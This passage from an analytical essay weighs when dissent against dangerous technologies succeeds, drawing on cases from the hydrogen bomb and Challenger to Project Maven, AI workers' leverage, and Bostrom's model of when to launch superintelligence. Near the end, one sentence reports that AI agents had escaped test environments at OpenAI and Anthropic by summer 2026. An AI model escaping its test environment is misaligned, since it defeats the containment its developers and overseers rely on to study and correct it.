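| Challenger launch, 1986 | No | Yes | Part | Part | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| Landmines, 1992–97 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Stopped, for members |
| Project Maven, 2018 | No | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Moved to other suppliers |
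| Police face recognition, 2018–20 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Left to other suppliers |
| Pause letter, 2023 | No | Part | No | No | Part | Part | Yes | No | Unchanged, on the public agenda |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Yes | No | No | Part | No | No | Yes | No | Unchanged, dismissal reversed |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | No | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Stopped |
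| Anthropic's two exceptions, 2026 | Part | Part | No | Yes | Part | No | Yes | No | Moved to other suppliers |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, 2026 | No | Part | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unchanged, on the public agenda |

In five cases, the activity stopped, slowed or came under new conditions. In three, one or more suppliers dropped out and others did the work. In the other six, the activity went ahead much as planned.

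The most consistent factor was a specific demand that could be met without giving up much. All eight cases in which somebody dropped out or changed course had one, while the other six had it only in part or not at all. All five outright successes also had allies, and in every one except the landmine ban, no rival was ready to step in.

Dissent also failed in some cases where the dissenters had allies or no rival was ready to act. Members of Congress shared the physicists' doubts about "Star Wars", and senators quoted Coxon's warning. The Challenger launch and the bombing of Hiroshima went ahead even though nobody else was ready to do either. Five of the six failures had few decision-makers, so that condition hardly distinguishes them from the successes. Scarce skills and recent shocks were each fully present in one success, one failure and one project that moved elsewhere. Frances Kelsey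 succeeded by using her formal authority, but OpenAI's directors used theirs and failed.

The result for demands that were easy to meet is probably too neat. Anyone filling in the table already knows how each story ended, and may call a demand easy to meet because the organisation accepted it. NASA could have waited for a warmer morning to launch Challenger. If that counts as easy to meet, the table includes an easy demand that failed, and the split between easy and hard demands is no longer clean.

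The four cases with fully checkable evidence also had allies and a modest demand, so we can't tell which of the three mattered. The three may also cause one another, because good evidence helps advocates decide what to ask for, and ministers can more easily support a modest demand. Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, and fourteen cases cover at most fourteen of them. The cases are also famous, so they have the same selection problem as the figures on whistleblowers.

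Two cases don't fit the pattern. The landmine campaign won a ban even though there had been no recent shock, many governments had to consent and several large armies kept their mines. Its supporters could proceed without the governments that refused because a partial ban still saved lives. The Thiokol engineers failed to stop the Challenger launch despite having scarce skills, few people to persuade and no rival to worry about. They had to prove that the launch was unsafe, and none of the eight columns measures the burden of proof.

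The columns also omit timing. The atomic scientists appealed after the main recommendation, when even a proposal that was easy to carry out would have required officials to reopen a settled question.

### Expertise and bargaining power

Research on AI workers treats scarce skills as more important than these fourteen cases suggest. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) studied campaigns from 2013 to 2019 and attributed their successes mainly to a shared culture and a shortage of researchers. Demis Hassabis had also pointed to the shortage in 2019, saying that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there were too few of them.

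Belfield looked at AI researchers first as experts whom governments consult. Such groups persuade best when an issue is new and uncertain, when they have good data and access to decision-makers, and when they agree with one another more than their opponents do. They also do better early, before politicians have fixed the terms of the debate. This helps explain why researchers influenced the talks on autonomous weapons early on. Belfield correctly expected their opportunity to shrink as the subject became more political.

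Researchers are also employees, and their bargaining power depends on how much a refusal hurts the employer compared with how much it hurts them. Belfield thought that consumer companies such as Google were more exposed to protest than firms with a few large clients, such as Palantir. Maven moved from Google to Palantir. Low union membership and confidentiality agreements weakened employees' bargaining power at both kinds of company.

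People outside an organisation can also impose the sanction. In April 2018 about 50 academics announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) over a research centre it ran with an arms company, Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon said that it would not work on lethal autonomous weapons. The promise required little of the university, which could keep the centre, and it is unclear whether KAIST gave up anything it had planned.

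Belfield's analysis fits less well where it calls employees a "veto player", a group whose consent is necessary for any change. On this view, American companies could take up military AI on a large scale only if the government, managers and staff all agreed. Google's employees had something like a veto over Google in 2018, but not over the Pentagon, which needed only one capable company whose staff would do the work.

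Nedzhvetskaya and Tan counted cases more systematically in their chapter *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2024, first circulated in 2021). They searched news archives for collective action in the technology industry between 2010 and 2020 and found more than 300 examples, 25 of which concerned AI. Ten of the 25 opposed particular contracts. This is consistent with the finding about specific demands, although journalists can also report on a contract more easily than on a dispute over a training method.

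A dispute over AI deployment can be divided into three steps. Somebody identifies a harm, managers decide what to do about it, and the staff respond. Employees mostly turn to open letters and strikes after managers decide against them. They justify their claim to a say in one of three ways: the system harms them, it uses their work for a purpose they reject, or they know its faults better than outsiders do. The third justification is older than the AI industry. In 1986, fourteen AT&T employees and thirty outside computer scientists wrote to President Reagan that the software for the "Star Wars" missile defense system would be too full of errors to run responsibly.

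The chapter also counts people who label data or work under an algorithm's control as AI workers. Their bargaining power depends little on rare skills. Uber drivers in Britain combined more than a thousand complaints about automated dismissals into one lawsuit in the Netherlands, and food delivery workers in China held 45 recorded strikes in 2019.

The list of 25 actions gives the number of participants but seldom the result, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Its examples suggest that the number of participants alone does little to determine the outcome. In June 2018 nine senior Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive military contracts, and Google reportedly postponed it. Two years later 250 Microsoft employees asked their company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. Microsoft ignored the request, but stopped selling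 face recognition to American police at about the same time, under much wider pressure.

The sample also depends on what English-language newspapers covered, so disputes that ended in a private meeting would be missing. In the wider collection, 58 percent of the actions took place at seven American companies.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain when policies change in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984. He thought three things develop largely independently in government: the problems people notice, the solutions specialists work on, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. When all three line up, a policy window opens briefly. He called these windows "opportunities for advocates of proposals to push their best pet solutions", as quoted in *Assessing agricultural gene editing regulation in Latin America*.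 *How to set the agenda for hepatitis C*, which applies the theory to health policy, warns that the chance is likely to pass if nobody connects the three.

This helps explain why shocks occur in both successes and failures. The Antarctic ozone hole appeared when a theory and negotiations were already in place. Coxon's resignation also drew attention to a problem, and Senator Warner had a bill ready three weeks later. But the president opposed regulation, so the political conditions were missing.

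An opportunity to change a decision can also arise without a disaster. After Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he needed an alternative. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the later bills dropped some of SB 1047's most disputed provisions, such as liability for developers. This made them easier for Newsom to sign.

Elections make some opportunities to change policy predictable. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised people who want AI legislation to prepare for the period just after the 2026 midterms and to pass something before the next primaries end that opportunity. That period has now begun. Three serious bills are before Congress, and the president can veto them.

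Kingdon's theory is weak as an explanation because it can fit any outcome. If a law passes, one can say the window was open, and if it fails, that one of the three parts was missing. The theory is more useful as advice to have a proposal ready. It also describes governments much better than companies, where a chief executive can withdraw a contract clause in an afternoon, roughly as OpenAI's leaders did with the exit agreements.

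Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025), in *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, questioned twelve people with influence over AI in government, business, universities and civil society. Most felt able to make major changes in their organisations, especially after a sudden upheaval from outside. One senator relied on interest groups to understand unfamiliar subjects but always asked them who disagreed and why. The senator discounted a group's view if it had left out a major objection that surfaced later.

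Few of the twelve had regular contact with interest groups outside their own institutions, though nearly all said people could reach them. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that informal influence over AI "remains elitist and siloed". A sample of twelve volunteers in North America and Europe cannot establish that, and the researchers say their findings may not generalise.

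### AI workers' leverage as AI does more of the work

Belfield thought AI workers might lose bargaining power because universities were training more of them. Belfield's paper did not discuss the possibility that AI would do part of their job. By early 2026, AI was generating half of new code at Google (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*), and the leading companies hoped to automate research as well.

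Automation can weaken a refusal even before a company dismisses anyone. Suppose a project needs 100 units of work a week, and 20 engineers do five units each. If five refuse, the project loses a quarter of its output. If AI then lets each engineer do 20 units, any five of them can do all the work, and the other 15 can refuse without delaying it.

Layoffs also make workers more cautious. Almost 400,000 technology workers lost their jobs between the start of 2025 and June 2026, according to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026). Emily Mazo, who studies the industry's labour movement at Columbia University, told Bansal that workers feel much more precarious than they did five or ten years ago. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and union member, said workers used to have several other jobs to go to. Without those options, employers have less reason to believe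 a threat to leave.

Insecurity has also given people a reason to organise, with modest results so far. More than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against a programme that recorded their computer use to train AI. Meta kept the programme but let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. At Oracle, more than 600 laid-off workers jointly asked for better severance pay. The company told them to write individually, and those letters achieved nothing either. Many people in these groups do not build AI models, so their difficulties may be weak evidence about how the few hundred researchers whom the leading companies compete to hire would fare.

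Google employees succeeded in their protest against Maven in 2018 and failed in their protest against classified work in 2026, but far fewer signed the second letter, and the Pentagon had other suppliers by then. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* notes that resistance to military work seemed to have weakened by 2025, which could reflect either less willingness to protest or less power. With these other differences, comparing the two protests doesn't isolate the effect of automation.

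The opposing view is that a few senior researchers now matter more than ever. If the company in the example keeps only the five engineers it needs, one engineer's refusal reduces its output by a fifth, up from a twentieth before. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to "a handful of humans" with few checks on them. An objection from one of those people would be hard to ignore. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a prediction by Anthropic that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Anyone who understands the system well enough to review it could then hold up all the work waiting for review.

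This influence may be limited. The company could rehire one of the 15 engineers it dismissed, or skip the review. Chan and colleagues point out that companies able to oversee their systems may still choose not to because of the cost. A reviewer has lasting power only if a law or contract requires the signature, as the drug laws did for Kelsey. Senior researchers may also be reluctant to object, since executives choose them and they tend to own valuable shares. Even Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, withdrew his support for Sam Altman's dismissal within days.

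Ordinary engineers have probably lost leverage since 2018, mostly because customers can now choose among several good models. It is less certain whether senior researchers have gained any. Chan and colleagues want companies to track how many researchers they employ, how those people spend their time, and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. Those figures would show whether the work depends on fewer people, but not whether any of those people would refuse to do it.

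When automation replaces people who could have refused to take part, Anthropic proposes that its model Claude refuse instead. Its constitution for Claude says that people seizing power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" such a power grab requires and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This covers only illegitimate power grabs, a much narrower category than the disputes in the table. Anthropic could also later train the model to comply, and a customer whose request is refused can try a competitor's model.

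## Whether the effects last, and whether delay does good

Google's employees changed their company's decision on Project Maven, but Palantir took over much of the work, so the Pentagon may have got its software at about the same time anyway. A rough formula separates winning an argument from slowing a technology:

expected delay = chance of success × length of the halt × (1 − replaceability)

Replaceability here means the share of the lost time that other people make up, from 0 to 1.

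Suppose an engineer has a 5 percent chance of persuading managers to stop a training run for 26 weeks, and other companies would make up 90 percent of the lost time. The expected delay is 0.05 × 26 × 0.1 = 0.13 weeks, or a little under a day. Now suppose three leading companies have a 20 percent chance of agreeing to stop for a year, and outsiders would make up 40 percent of the lost time. The expected delay is 0.2 × 52 × 0.6, or about 6.2 weeks.

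That average combines an 80 percent chance of no delay with a 20 percent chance of about 31 weeks. Adding a fourth company might cut replaceability to 10 percent, but if its reluctance lowered the chance of agreement to 12 percent, the expected delay would fall to 5.6 weeks. The three factors also affect one another, because a longer halt is harder to win and gives outsiders more time to catch up.

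The formula leaves out precedent. If the engineer loses the argument but the company adopts a written review for later training runs, the objection may matter far more than a day's delay. The formula also leaves out changes to the public agenda, which can lead to a law years later. And it gives a week's delay the same value whether researchers use it to learn to detect a dangerous model or nobody does anything useful.

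These side effects can also be harmful. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and reject a later one when they need it. If it exempts national security, the work may move from civilian laboratories to military ones, which are less open to scrutiny.

### "If I refuse, someone worse will do it"

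People who build AI often argue that refusing would only leave the work to someone less careful. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They helped found OpenAI that December. Anthropic argues similarly in its constitution for Claude that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier.

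The argument that someone worse will take the job is sometimes right. If a careful tester resigns and the company hires a replacement who signs whatever managers want, the public is worse off. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he declines, a keener chemist will take it. Williams thought that a theory under which George should simply accept leaves out his special responsibility for what he himself does.

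That reply won't persuade people who judge actions only by their results, but the argument also has weaknesses by that standard. A new company usually adds to the competition instead of replacing a competitor, as happened when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. So as more people act on the belief that AI is coming regardless, they make it more likely to be true.

The argument also doesn't justify opposing a rule that binds everyone. A company that builds only because its rivals are reckless should welcome a law that stops them all, at least if the law works. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would also have covered its competitors, though it said it preferred federal rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently offered to accept common limits, which fits the argument better, but nobody has tested those offers yet.

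### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

A secret argument in Washington in 1949 centred on replaceability. On 23 September President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Within two weeks Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an intensive effort to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

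The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The committee met on 29 and 30 October, and all eight members present opposed an all-out programme. They thought the bomb had a better than even chance of working within five years. Their main objection was that its power had no upper limit, so using it would mean slaughtering civilians on a vast scale. The same report recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield, so the members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

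Oppenheimer and five others wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They argued that building one would not deter the Soviets from doing the same, and that America's atomic bombs could answer an attack. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one. They thought outsiders could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

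McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, described the outcome in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The commissioners split three to two in the advisers' favour, and Truman appointed a committee of three officials to settle it. The advisers kept their views secret, as instructed, while the bomb's supporters lobbied the Pentagon and Congress. On 31 January 1950 the three officials met Truman for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, they nodded, and he said the country had no choice.

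Oppenheimer later lost his influence because of his dissent. In 1954 the government withdrew his security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he conceded under questioning that the majority's statement had opposed the whole programme, not only a crash effort.

The Soviet Union was already studying the bomb before Truman's decision. Igor Tamm's group of physicists, which included Andrei Sakharov, began investigating its feasibility in June 1948, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. But the work sped up after Truman's decision. Goncharov (1996) recounts in *Thermonuclear Milestones* that a Soviet committee discussed the project within four days of the decision, and that the government ordered construction work on 26 February.

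Herbert York, a physicist who had run an American weapons laboratory, later tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he assumed that the Soviets would have gone ahead anyway and that the Americans would have started their own programme in earnest after the Soviet test of August 1953. The bomb in that test got part of its energy from fusion but was probably smaller than the largest American atomic bomb.

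| | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

The world's first superbomb arrives about three years late in both of York's cases, and the United States is never far behind. York expected the Soviets to take longer without the American test of 1952, which showed them that a better design existed and whose fallout may have given them clues about how it worked. So when the leader in a race holds back, its rivals may slow down too. The same could apply to an AI company whose new models show competitors what is possible.

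York thought the delay had much less than an even chance of leading to an agreement to forgo the bomb, but that the chance was worth a small risk. Sakharov was more sceptical, and later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity and exploited it. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* adds that those leaders needed no persuading to build the bomb. This doesn't contradict York, who had already assumed they would try to build it.

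Bundy found York convincing on the technology but not on the politics, because a president who chose restraint could not easily have survived politically if the Soviets then appeared to make a breakthrough. He thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given. But nobody offered Truman a third option, a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing. Such a ban would have needed no inspectors and would have let research on paper continue. Bundy admitted that Stalin might have refused it.

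*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) sets aside York's hypothetical worlds to show how often the scientists changed sides. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported the bomb during the war, opposed it in late 1945 and supported it again by 1947. The history therefore can't settle whether restraint was possible, but it suggests that the majority made a tactical mistake by asking Truman to give up the bomb whatever Stalin did. Truman would have found a conditional offer easier to accept.

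### How quickly limits come undone

A limit usually lasts longer if more people have to agree to remove it. A company can drop a voluntary norm by editing a web page, as Google did with its weapons pledge. A contract lasts until it expires or the parties rewrite it, and a large customer can demand new terms at renewal. Repealing a statute takes a majority in the legislature and, in the United States, usually the signature of a governor or president. The American drug law that followed thalidomide has lasted more than sixty years.

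Treaties take years to negotiate, but a country can leave one quickly. The landmine treaty requires only six months' notice, which several of Russia's neighbours have given. A government can also stay in a treaty and break it secretly, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Regulators can similarly weaken a statute by no longer enforcing it.

The Montreal Protocol has been much more durable. No country has left it, partly because manufacturers invested in substitutes for CFCs and few now want the old products back. This is an example of path dependence, in which early choices lead to investments that make it harder to change course.

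Path dependence can just as easily keep a harmful technology in place. Suppose a hospital would gain $5 million by replacing a flawed AI system, but would have to spend $1 million to rebuild each program connected to it. With three connected programs, the hospital would still gain $2 million by switching, but with ten it would lose $5 million, so it would keep the flawed system.

In a larger example, the economist Robin Cowan (1990) traced the dominance of light-water nuclear reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, to the US Navy's choice of them for submarines. Manufacturers gained experience with that design and governments subsidised it, so rival designs never caught up. It is hard to know whether the rivals would have been better. Economists also disagree about whether the QWERTY keyboard is an inferior early standard or an adequate one.

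David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change while people know little about its effects, and hard to change once they know more. Early dissenters therefore ask for changes that are easier to make, but they have weaker evidence. For the hydrogen bomb, the best time for a test ban was before the first test, when nobody could yet prove that the weapon would work.

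Restrictions can become entrenched too. Bostrom worries that a brief AI moratorium could turn into a permanent ban without anyone deciding on one. If the technology would have saved lives, a lasting restriction does more damage than a weak one.

### Nuclear power and Golden Rice

Pushkar Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would otherwise have generated the same electricity, and multiplied that electricity by estimates of how many deaths each fuel causes per unit through air pollution and accidents. Their figures were about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 0.07 for nuclear. A dozen large reactors produce roughly 100 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, generating that much electricity would cause about 2,900 deaths with coal and 7 with nuclear.

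The coal figure comes from statistical links between pollution and mortality, and it could be about four times too high or too low. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected that energy efficiency and renewables could have replaced some of the nuclear plants, in which case nuclear power saved fewer lives than estimated. The estimate also covers reactors that countries built, so it does not measure the harm done by opponents of nuclear power. Many American utilities cancelled reactors in the 1970s and 1980s because costs had soared and demand for electricity was growing slowly.

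Germany provides better evidence of what opposition did, because the government closed working reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to estimate how the country's power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal and imported electricity filled most of the gap. In a 2019 version of their study, they estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The closures also reduced the risk of a nuclear accident, but the researchers concluded that this benefit was much smaller than the harm.

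Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries. Scientists announced the rice in 2000, and Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against it. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimated that the delay in introducing the rice led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over about a decade. They combined estimates of the harm from vitamin A deficiency with assumptions about how many people would eat the rice and how much it would help them.

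Their estimate assumes the rice was ready for farmers in the early 2000s. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and researchers did not announce a much richer one until 2005. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover (2016) argued that breeding problems, including poor yields in field trials, explained much of the delay. Vitamin A capsules also reach many of the same children, so the rice might have added less than its supporters hoped.

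Opponents still caused some of the delay. Protesters destroyed a trial field in the Philippines in 2013. The country approved the rice for cultivation in 2021, but in 2024 an appeals court revoked the permit in a case that Greenpeace and farmers' groups had brought. The court cited a lack of scientific certainty about safety. Opponents had put the burden of proof on the applicant, much as Kelsey had, but this time the delay probably harmed malnourished children.

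### GPT-2 and other early alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs, but released only a small version. It feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity and making its work harder to check. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

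The halt lasted nine months, but two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full model after six, using about $50,000 of donated computing. Their release shortened the effective delay by a third.

The alarm about GPT-2 now looks overstated. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers rated text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the next-largest version (6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10). But OpenAI had admitted at the time that it might be wrong, and described the staged release as an experiment. It was right about the kind of misuse to expect. In 2024 it reported that five covert influence campaigns had used its later models, though none had reached many people.

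Biologists' early fears about recombinant DNA look overstated too. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules within a few years, and James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. That halt did little harm because it was short.

A warning can be reasonable even if the harm never happens. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent should expect no disaster nine times out of ten. But the public may not take those odds into account, and Bostrom lists lost credibility among the drawbacks of calling for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

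### The ethics of delay

A delay in medicine or energy can lead to thousands or millions of deaths. Some philosophers think a delay in reaching superintelligence could mean the loss of far more lives. Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* that for every second we delay settling our region of the universe, we lose the potential for more than ten trillion human lives.

Bostrom nonetheless concluded that safety matters much more than speed for anyone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives, because extinction would lose the whole future and delay only a small part of it. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up 1 percent of that time, so it would be worth waiting about that long to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

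This reasoning includes the loss of people who might never exist. On a "person-affecting" view, only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people alive today die of old age before the technology can help them.

His 2026 paper works out that balance. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, because about 170,000 people already die every day. Suppose people alive now have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

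(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x can be as high as 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Waiting may still be better than launching at once, because safety research can reduce the risk. If people have 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5 percent of them die each year. In a simplified version of Bostrom's model, another year's wait is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percent of its current value. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a relative gain of 10 percent, so waiting is worthwhile. After almost nine years, the risk is down to 20 percent. Another year would raise the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of 2.5 percent, which only just offsets the deaths.

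Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours quick development followed by a pause, often of months or a few years, before full deployment. On this view, the weeks before release would be the best time for an employee to object. His plan depends on developers being able to study such a system without losing control of it, but AI agents had already escaped test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic by the summer of 2026.

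A serious weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient consents to an operation, while a company that launches superintelligence takes the risk for eight billion people. Average life expectancy also hides how the outcomes are distributed, since it rises even at a risk just under 97 percent, when everyone will almost certainly die. Bostrom's later calculations give less weight to very long lives, which favours more caution. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper as a case for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible view.

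Others draw the conclusion he avoids. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will cause deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Andreessen assumes the AI would work as hoped. He also treats all AI as one thing, although a halt on the most powerful new models need not stop hospitals from using existing ones or researchers from building specialised medical tools. If those tools extended people's lives, the best wait for superintelligence would be longer in Bostrom's model.

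Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, start from a much higher estimate of the danger. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for an internationally coordinated halt until researchers can justify confidence that AI development is safe, which Barnett and Scher say might take decades. They list slower benefits from AI among the drawbacks of a halt. Bostrom's model also supports long delays when the initial risk is very high and research reduces it slowly. If research barely reduces an extreme risk, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

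People's interests also differ, because a healthy 20-year-old can wait 30 years for a safer system and most 80-year-olds can't. Bostrom therefore argues that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch, and that giving priority to the worst-off would shorten the best delay. Many of these people may still prefer a later launch, if only for their grandchildren's sake.
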